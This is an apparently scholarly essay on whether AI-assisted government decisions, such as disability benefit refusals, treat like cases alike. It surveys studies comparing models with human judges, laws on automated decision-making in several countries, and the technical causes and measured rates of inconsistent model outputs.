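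The evidence on human officials fits this reply less well than one might expect. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied the judges of Canada's Federal Court who review refusals of refugee status. One judge decides whether a claimant has an arguable case, and a different judge usually hears the case. Norris used the second decision to check the first. If two judges let through the same number of claimants but one judge's claimants win more often at the hearing, that judge was probably better at recognising strong cases. He estimated that even judges who approve the same share of claimants would disagree on 13 percent of all claimants, and that an equally strict colleague would reject about 58 percent of the claimants the average judge approved. The disagreement seemed to come from individual errors in assessing cases, not from different philosophies or readings of the statute.

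Norris also describes a 1974 experiment in which Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 American judges identical cases to sentence. The sentences differed widely, but only a few judges were consistently harsh or lenient, and they accounted for little of the disparity. The cases were hypothetical, so judges may have taken less care than usual. Still, both studies suggest that much of the variation in human decisions is hard to predict even when you know who the judge is.

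Models are not purely random either. The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues found a steady preference for applicants from minority religions, and differences caused by wording can also be systematic. So the contrast oversimplifies both people and models. Even if it held, it would not obviously favour people. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that asylum results were associated with the judge's gender and previous career, and Baker would be unlikely to accept either as a reason for refusing him. The better argument for patterns is that someone can find and correct them. Norris found that Canadian judges became much more consistent in their first year, and that a 1988 reform to stop governments appointing unqualified judges also helped.

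### One model in every office

A strict judge affects only the people assigned to that judge, but a model used in every office could make the same mistake about every claimant in the country whose doctor writes "approximately". Its answers could all agree and still be wrong, like those of Fischman's two judges who are always wrong in the same way.

Experiments suggest that this could happen. Researchers gave sexual assault cases to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their judgments with those of human jurors. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that the models varied less than people. But according to *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, they returned guilty verdicts in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for people. They also rated guilt as more likely when the complainant had reported the assault sooner, which had little effect on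 the human jurors. If every court used these models, every complainant who had waited would be at a disadvantage. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and found that they did modestly better than people overall. Academic credentials and similar prestige swayed the models much less, but they had a stronger tendency than people to see victims as virtuous.

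Supporters can answer that a shared mistake is easier to fix than inconsistency among 1,500 disability judges. A test on a few thousand files might expose the mistake, and a single correction would then help everyone. This is a good answer if somebody runs the test, but until then the mistake affects far more people than one bad judge could. It may also survive an appeal. Reconsideration now gives a claimant a second person who may see the file differently, but that review is much less independent if both officials rely on the same model.

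### Consistency and individual circumstances

Administrative law also forbids officials to apply a rule so rigidly that they ignore individual circumstances. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Britain's highest court let the ministry keep its policy, but only because it had been willing to listen to arguments for an exception. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach when it upheld Social Security's grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The agency could settle by rule which kinds of jobs exist, but it still had to assess each claimant's abilities and allow evidence that the grid did not fit their case.

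Two research projects have compared how models and people weigh rules against circumstances. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment in which other researchers had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an invented appeal in a war crimes case. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was presented sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. The reverse was true of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, but none worked.

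*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a larger study, with about 50,000 decisions across six experiments. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2024 and 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than people's. Unlike people, though, the models mostly did not balance the legal rule against the justice of the case. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring them to give reasons made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than people.

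How much this matters depends on the decision. Sympathy is not a criterion for disability benefits, so an official who approves Adams because his letter is touching has made a mistake that GPT-4o might avoid. Rigidity would do more harm where officials are legally expected to make allowances, as with late applications or humanitarian visas. According to The Living Library's *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese himself has acknowledged that an automated state might be less empathic, though he warns against overstating the empathy of existing bureaucracies. Katz and Zamir's results also suggest that whoever writes the model's instructions could set the balance between rules and fairness for every claimant at once, perhaps without noticing.

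These experiments used older models and short invented cases. They also compared many people with a few models, which is not quite a like-for-like test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, and the sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied much less than the judges' did. The judges' variation includes differences of temperament, whereas repeated answers from one model are more like asking one judge 123 times. The comparison is still fair from a defendant's position, because the defendant faces either a randomly chosen judge or the model. The paper also reports that the models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. It treats this as a sign of accuracy, but it would also happen if the models tended towards moderate sentences, and the average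 would be wrong if the judges shared a bias.

### Whether anyone can question the decision-maker

In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described another experiment in which judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner still preferred human judges, partly because models cannot reliably explain what caused their decisions. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

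This is weaker than it sounds for someone in Baker's position. The *Morgan* rule normally prevents him from questioning the official about how he reached the decision, and a person's account of their own reasons may be wrong too. A human official is more useful to Baker before the decision, because at a hearing Baker can notice that the judge has misunderstood his ten-minute limit and correct the mistake. A supervisor can also later ask a judge about a strange run of refusals. An agency can instead test its model on altered files, but Baker cannot do this unless the agency gives him access.

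Comparing a model with human officials also does more to justify buying the model than to justify refusing someone. If an agency shows that its model varies less than its officials did, it has a good reason to use the model, but it still has not identified any difference between Adams and Baker. In *M.D. Anderson*, the Fifth Circuit asked why the health department had treated two similar losses of data differently, not whether the department was more consistent than other regulators. Courts have tolerated human variation largely because the law gives officials room for judgment, and a model's lower error rate does not show that anyone exercised judgment about Baker.

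Most of these studies also compare a model alone with a person alone, but an AI-assisted decision involves both. If every official follows the model, their decisions may become more uniform. If strict officials override its approvals and generous ones override its refusals, most of the old differences will remain, and the model's own variation may add to them. An agency could test this by giving the same files to several officials, some with the model's recommendation and some without, and counting how often officials within each group disagree. The group without recommendations would also provide the human baseline needed for the argument, which random assignment can only estimate within wide limits.

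## The view that legislation must set the limits

An agency could run that test on its own officials, but a judge hearing Baker's case would be unlikely to order it. Supporters of legislation see this as typical of courts, which they say encounter automated systems late, see one decision at a time and rarely learn how a system works. They argue that legislatures should therefore decide in advance what agencies may automate and what they must disclose. The argument has gone furthest in Britain, where the official law reform body has taken it up.

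### What a court can find out

In *AI and Public Law* (2025), the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales examined how English judicial review would cope with automated decisions. A claimant must apply promptly and within three months, although a judge can extend the time. Usually nobody questions witnesses, and the agency must hand over documents only if the court orders it to. The agency does owe a duty of candour, so it must explain the relevant facts honestly, including those that hurt its case. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies before a claim begins. Baker would need the information that early because he must persuade a judge that his case is arguable before it can go ahead, and all he has is a letter that may not mention a model. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often do not know that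 AI is affecting their rights, and called the law "patchy and confused".

If Baker does get to court, the judge will normally decide only his case. Sales notes that the court has no formal procedure for examining all the claims about the same algorithm together, although one mistake in it may affect thousands of people. The UK Supreme Court also discouraged broader challenges in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021). It held that judges should ask whether officials can operate a policy lawfully, and warned that courts are poorly equipped to work out statistically whether a policy creates too great a risk of unfairness. Evidence that a model refuses the same file in three runs out of ten would require this kind of statistical assessment. The agency could answer that its policy is lawful because officials are supposed to check every recommendation.

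*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, by Tomlinson and McGurk, reports that the British government's public register describes more than a hundred AI tools, but that very few disputes about them have reached a full judgment. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had counted 55 tools used in administrative decisions by 2025. Its *Public law litigation in the automated state* warns that automation may develop unlawfully if judges do not examine it.

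Tomlinson and McGurk add that the uncertainty also harms agencies, because losing a single case could disrupt operations that depend on a tool. In one of the rare cases about automated decisions, the department argued openly that losing would disrupt a significant part of its work and cost a great deal. Such arguments may make judges cautious. Sales suggests that judges could give an agency time to repair a generally effective system instead of making the agency scrap it.

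### The reform projects

The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) describes judicial review as "not well-suited" to examining automated decisions and calls developing a coherent legal framework "the most significant current challenge in public law". The Commission uses "automated decision-making" broadly, to include systems with varying amounts of human input, so its project could cover AI-assisted decisions.

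The project starts with a scoping phase to identify the main systems in use and the legal obstacles they face. It could lead to an overarching framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project among 20 under way in April 2026 but gives no date for a first paper. The Commission suggested the subject in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but stopped planning new work in February 2023 and resumed only after the 2024 election. Tomlinson and McGurk expect the process to take several more years.

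New Zealand started later, with a review announced on 21 April 2026. According to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the country has no overarching law on the subject and agencies tend to handle the legal risks separately, which can lead to both poor practice and needless caution. The terms of reference expressly include systems that recommend an outcome to a human, score a person or sort files. The Commission will consider whether agencies need specific legal authority to use such systems, and whether any new rules should apply when a human makes the final decision. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028, and the government will then decide whether to act.

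The New Zealand review might still miss Baker's problem, because the Commission's list of risks includes bias and error but not different answers to the same file. The Commission mentions more consistent decisions as a possible benefit of automation. Sales likewise assumes that automated systems will, at least in theory, produce consistent outputs. That assumption is wrong for many uses of language models, because their outputs vary from one run to the next.

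Australia has had a pressing reason to legislate since Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing the government money, often by averaging a year's income across fortnights. The scheme would have done well on a test of consistency because it applied the same faulty calculation to everyone. A royal commission found it unlawful in July 2023 and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). It again promised a framework in July 2026, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

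Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill and said its own consultations were continuing.

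### Limits already in force

Several European countries already restrict automated decisions. Their rules mostly cover decisions that no person makes, so their effect on Baker depends on how much an official must do before the rules stop applying to a decision.

Germany's general rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling note. Under the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, while a margin of assessment is room for judgment about whether they are met. One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue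 fully automated broadcasting fee notices if there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

Section 35a would not cover a decision in which an official signs a model's recommendation, because that decision is not entirely automated. The section keeps a person involved in discretionary decisions, where *Selbstbindung* matters most, but it does not control how much that person relies on a model. It would also not be the main rule for a disability benefit, because Germany's social code has its own provision, which allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

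France has a stricter rule on explanation. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, upheld a statute that lets agencies base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Opponents had objected that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so that officials would not know which rules had decided a case. The Council accepted the statute because it came with safeguards:

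- The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and describe its main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- People must be able to appeal within the administration, where the agency may not rely solely on the algorithm again.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, which includes health data.

The Council also held that the agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, clearly and in detail, how it applied the algorithm to the person. An agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

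An ordinary language model does not revise itself during use, so the ban on self-revising algorithms would not cover it. The duty to explain would probably rule it out anyway, and a ban on health data would certainly rule out using Baker's medical file. But these bars apply only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so they would not apply if an official considered the file and signed the decision. The French duty to disclose also covers decisions based only partly on an algorithm. The detailed rules require the agency to state on request how far the algorithm contributed, so Baker might at least learn that a model had recommended refusing him.

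The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to covering a signed recommendation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked a German credit agency how it had calculated her score. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

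By the same reasoning, a recommendation to refuse Baker could count as a decision if officials nearly always followed it. The Court was worried that a separate company could otherwise avoid explaining its score, however, and it might see less need to extend the rule to a tool that an agency runs itself. The rule may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on amending the GDPR on 21 October, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. (The EU's AI Act adds separate duties on matters such as testing and logging.)

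Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make such decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Health data remains more restricted. To refuse Baker automatically on the basis of his medical file, a British agency would need his explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

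The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) describes how the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, interpreted this in draft guidance. The official must review the decision while it can still change, have the power to change it, and understand the system's logic and limits. The official must also consider the relevant data and do all this for every person, since spot checks leave some decisions unchecked. Under this test, Baker's refusal would count as solely automated if the official signed it without opening the file, but not if the official read the file and agreed with the model, though Baker would have trouble showing which had happened.

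Even where these rules apply, they do not require an agency to give like cases the same answer. Under the British safeguards, Baker could ask a person to look at his claim again, but that person would not have to compare it with Adams's. The German rule helps indirectly, because when a statute leaves no room for judgment, a court can correct a wrong answer without comparing the case with another.

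### Whether general principles could do the job

A critic of this view could reply that courts already have principles that apply to the official who signs. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, agrees that the new British safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, but argues that the duty from *Tameside* (1976) to take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts can cover them. In that case, a minister had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools instead of keeping its grammar schools. He doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him, and Lord Diplock found that he had not taken such steps to learn whether the council could manage without the teachers.

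Huq applies this duty to AI. An official who relies heavily on a model should check the facts of the case and also find out whether the model is suitable and reliable. This duty resembles the one Ascher and Lewis find in American law, but it comes from a case about a single decision rather than a general rule, so it fits Baker better.

The duty is hard to enforce, though. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the court said it is mainly for the public body to decide how far to inquire. Judges step in only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, questions whether this test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an official relies on a model, the harder it is to decide rationally without knowing whether the model works. Huq's argument is persuasive for an agency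 that never checked whether its model gives the same answer twice. But an agency that ran even a modest test would probably satisfy a court, and a statute could set a higher standard.

Sales also thinks judges can adapt. They could apply the duty of candour before a claim starts, extend the three-month limit and use pilot cases for problems that affect many people. If there are signs of a wider fault, they could make the agency explain how its system works. Existing law may contain something like the German rule, because an official with a discretionary power must not hand it to someone else or apply a policy blindly. Sales therefore suggests that automating such decisions without that official's oversight may be unlawful. He still believes that Parliament is best placed to say where automation is inappropriate, though it has little time to do so, and that judicial review will not be a complete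 solution.

Adaptation could also hurt claimants. Sales suggests that courts might in principle be more willing to accept reasons supplied later if an automated system gave none at the time, because requiring immediate reasons could slow the system down. He wants judges to examine such reasons carefully, but any relaxation would weaken the rule against after-the-fact justification at a time when language models make such reasons easy to produce.

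Another objection is that rules about a particular technology age quickly. The French ban on self-revising algorithms is already dated, because it does not address systems that can give different outputs for the same input each time they run. Legislators can partly avoid this problem by regulating what a system does. New Zealand's terms of reference, for example, cover a system that recommends an outcome, whether it follows fixed rules or generates text. Article 22 of the GDPR also names no particular technology, which helped the Court of Justice apply it to credit scores.

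Legislation may also loosen the limits, as Britain's did in 2025. Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised an Australian bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, because it would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. They wanted it to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to provide for effective oversight and review. A parliament under pressure to cut costs might prefer the bill without these changes.

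The most serious weakness of the existing statutes is that an agency may be able to satisfy them with a formal human signature. If a rule covers only fully automated decisions, the agency can have an official sign off at the end and continue much as before. Australia's Senate has tried to prevent this in aged care, where the government's assessment tool had drawn 834 requests for internal review. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgment, though the lower house had yet to vote on it. Such a law would help if assessors had the time and confidence to disagree with the tool. Otherwise they could approve its answers and record that they had used their judgment, much as the Canadian letter to Kémy Adé included invented job duties and stated that an officer had verified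 them.

A statute could instead attach duties to the recommendation, regardless of what the official does next. The French disclosure duty works roughly like this. A legislature could go further and bar officials from relying on a model until the agency has measured how often the model gives different answers on the same file. That requirement would apply to Baker's refusal whether or not anyone had read his file.

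## How much language model outputs vary on equivalent inputs

An agency can measure how often its model gives different answers on the same file by running the file through it repeatedly. Researchers who tested models this way found almost no variation on multiple-choice tests of legal knowledge, but conflicting answers on up to half of a set of hard legal questions. Most of the models they tested came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may vary less. Engineers have identified the main cause of variation between runs and know how to remove it, but few commercial services have done so.

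### Sampling and the temperature setting

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours more likely pieces of text when it draws the next one. The software raises each of the model's probabilities to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely piece.

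In the earlier example, the model has written "The medical evidence" and gives a probability of 0.5 to "supports" and 0.4 to "does", as in "does not support". If the remaining 0.1 goes to "suggests", the chance of each word depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | "supports" | "does" | "suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% | under 0.1% |
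| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely word. Low temperatures above zero reduce variation less than one might expect when two words are close in probability. At 0.2, a quarter of the runs would still begin the sentence that leads to a refusal.

Agencies that use the newest commercial models often can't lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, its service rejects any request that changes the temperature from the default on Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and on later Opus models. Anthropic also tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to leave the setting out. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, seem to have similar limits. According to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, they generally accept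 no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 does if the user turns reasoning off. Anthropic recommends guiding its models through written instructions instead. Clear instructions may make one answer much more likely than the others, but the software still draws its answer at random.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Even with the temperature at zero, which removes the random draw, the same file often produces different text from one run to the next. In its guide, Anthropic warns former users of the setting that it "never guaranteed identical outputs". *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation to the way computers round numbers combined with the way servers share work among users.

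Computers store most numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact answer of zero.

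A model's probabilities come from enormous numbers of additions, so their last digits also depend on the order of those additions. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order mostly doesn't change for the reason engineers commonly gave, which was that graphics chips do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable sequence. When the lab multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was identical every time.

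The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the service. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its programs divide up the additions in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. Baker's file might share a batch with fifty others on a busy morning and with two in the evening. No information from the other files enters his, but the batch size affects the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding and the last digits of each probability.

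Usually this makes no difference to the text. But if two words are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 pieces of text. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

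Both statements are true, so the experiment is evidence that the model's text varies, but not that its conclusions do. Baker would be affected only if a near-tie occurred at a point that could change the model's conclusion, such as when it assesses whether a man who can stand for ten minutes could do seated work.

The company then rewrote the three operations responsible so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement.

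### Which services offer repeatable output

Free software for running downloadable models soon included the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode within weeks, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. In 50 trials with a small Qwen model, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the repeatable mode gave the same output each time for every prompt. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode in another widely used program, still in beta, which its developers have checked on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the same property into the software for its V4 model, mainly to help with debugging and training, according to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026).

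Both free programs can also make random draws repeatable. A computer's "random" choices come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed produces the same choices. An agency that knew the seed could therefore reproduce a recommendation exactly, even with the temperature above zero.

The large commercial providers have also offered seeds, but with weaker promises. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a fixed seed as a "best effort" to repeat a response. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the system configuration match. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, written in 2023, promised outputs that would "mostly be identical". OpenAI may now be dropping the feature. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post, reports that it is marked as obsolete in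 the company's older interface and missing from the newer one.

*The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026) reports that no major commercial provider had put the Thinking Machines fix into its general service by June 2026, because most customers care more about speed. Cohere's *Temperature* states that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output". That may be true if Cohere runs its models in an unusual way, but the Thinking Machines result is a reason to test the claim before relying on it.

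One smaller company, EigenCloud, sells repeatability as its main feature. Its *EigenAI Overview* promises exactly the same output for the same request and settings. The service runs only open models, and customers must apply for access. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports that repeatability adds less than 2 percent to running time. *EigenAI* (2026), a technical paper, shows that the system was designed with blockchains in mind, where other people must be able to check a result by recomputing it. An agency defending a decision would have a similar need.

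For now, an agency that wants repeatable output will probably have to run an open model itself or use a specialist service. Even then, the output is guaranteed to repeat only on the same set-up. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or a new release of the underlying software can change the results of the model's calculations.

### Changes of version

A supplier can also change the system between two claims. In its 2023 guidance on seeds, OpenAI said that it updated its server configuration perhaps "a few times a year", and that this could change the outputs. Each answer came with a short code, called a system fingerprint, that changed when the configuration did. An agency would have little chance of noticing that Adams's and Baker's files had gone through different configurations unless it kept these codes.

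An agency can avoid larger changes by asking for a specific version of a model, but suppliers do not keep old versions for long. OpenAI plans to shut down the 13 November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months later. Amazon's commitment to offer Claude Opus 4.7 on its cloud service runs only until 16 April 2027, a year after the model's launch (AWS, *Claude Opus 4.7*). A disputed benefit claim can easily last longer than that, so the agency might be unable to rerun the model by the time a judge asks about it.

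The same instructions can also work differently on a new version of a model. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 and does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. Suppose an agency had told its model to accept doctors' rough estimates of how long a claimant can stand. The older version might also have accepted estimates about sitting, while the newer one might not. The agency could then refuse more claims even though nobody there had changed the instructions. A later upgrade, to Claude Opus 5, turned on intermediate reasoning for requests that had previously run without it. Anthropic publishes these changes before a customer switches, so an agency can compare the two versions on old files.

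### Repeated runs on legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that models' legal conclusions vary, and not just their wording. The study used 500 cases in which a panel of US federal appeals judges had split over who should win. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph for each side's best arguments, with the names changed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro who should win each case, 20 times per model, with the temperature at zero.

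The researchers called a model unstable on a question if the party it named as the winner changed between runs. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 53 questions (10.6 percent), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0 percent) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4 percent). They compare this instability to the conduct of James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job after settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair gave the arguments different weight. One question, about free speech in business, depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary. In some runs the models answered that it did, and in others that it did not. An official who saw only one of these answers could not have told from it that another run might reach the opposite conclusion.

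The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on just 24 questions, two of them about social security, though only about 11 or 12 would have been expected if each model's instability had been unrelated to the others'. This suggests that instability was not limited to truly borderline cases, which officials could have given more attention. Longer questions made Gemini slightly less stable and had no clear effect on the other two models.

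These questions are much harder than an average benefit claim. Experienced judges had disagreed about every one, and the researchers told o1 to present both sides with equal strength. GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the real courts about 53 or 54 percent of the time and Gemini 46 percent, which is close to guessing. Many files in an ordinary caseload point clearly one way, and a model would probably give the same answer on those every time. The results are therefore better evidence about borderline claims than about how often models are inconsistent overall.

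The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them (28 percent, with a margin of error of 12 points), which was probably better than GPT-4o at temperature zero, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1. Intermediate reasoning may lead different runs to the same conclusion even when their wording differs, but the researchers could not test this because OpenAI does not disclose enough about either model. If this explanation is right, an agency may not lose much stability by using a newer reasoning model whose temperature it cannot set.

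Another set of tests followed in December 2025. The National Law Review report on 12,000 tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, released in 2024 and 2025. Each task ran 1,000 times under settings chosen to keep the output as consistent as possible. Differences of wording did not count, so "No" and "Unenforceable" were the same answer to a question about a contract clause. The results depended heavily on the type of task:

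| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis (applying law to new facts) | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Legal research (finding and citing authorities) | under 26% | 21–75% |

The low figures for analysis overstate how much the outcomes varied, because the test required the reasoning to match as well as the outcome. Two runs that refused Baker for different reasons would have counted as inconsistent. That difference matters to an agency that must give its real reasons, but it is less serious than approving one claimant and refusing another.

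The report recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, since the simpler versions did much better. This should help, but small inconsistencies accumulate. If an agency divides a claim into five questions and the model is 92 percent consistent on each, all five answers will match in only about 66 percent of cases (0.92⁵), assuming the variations are independent. A change in one answer will not always change the outcome, however.

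Older results are mostly of historical interest. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) found significant inconsistencies in six models, but these included GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, which were already out of date when the paper appeared.

### The chance that two claimants get different answers

None of these percentages is the chance that Adams and Baker would get different recommendations, but that chance is easy to work out. Suppose their files are word for word the same and the model recommends approval with probability *p* each time. Adams is approved and Baker refused with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so they diverge with probability

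2*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.7, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. The maximum is 50 percent, when *p* is 0.5.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted a question as unstable even if 19 of the 20 answers agreed. With that split, two identical files would receive different answers about 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a split of ten to ten. If every unstable question had split 19 to 1, two identical files posing one of the 500 questions would have received different answers in roughly 1 percent of cases with Claude 3.5, 4 percent with GPT-4o and 5 percent with Gemini 1.5. If every unstable question had split ten to ten, the figures would have been roughly 5, 22 and 25 percent. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini drew nearly unanimous answers, which suggests that the true figures for those two models were well below the upper ends of these ranges.

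An agency can reduce the variation by running each file several times and taking the majority answer. With five runs and *p* at 0.7, the majority favours approval when at least three runs do, which happens about 84 percent of the time. Two identical files then diverge with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27 percent. The benefit depends on how close the case is:

| Chance of approval in one run | Divergence with one run | Divergence with the majority of five |
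|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% |

Majority voting almost eliminates occasional slips but does little for files on which the model is nearly undecided. With *p* at 0.7, an agency would need 21 runs to reduce the divergence to about 5 percent. It would do better to send an official any file on which five runs disagree, because the disagreement is useful information that the majority answer would hide.

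The number of runs also limits what a test can rule out. Suppose Baker's file produces a refusal 20 times in a row. The model might still recommend approval now and then. If it did so in 5 percent of runs, 20 runs would all agree about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). To find the highest rate that remains plausible, a statistician looks for the value of *q* at which 20 matching answers would occur only 5 percent of the time:

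(1 − *q*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.14.

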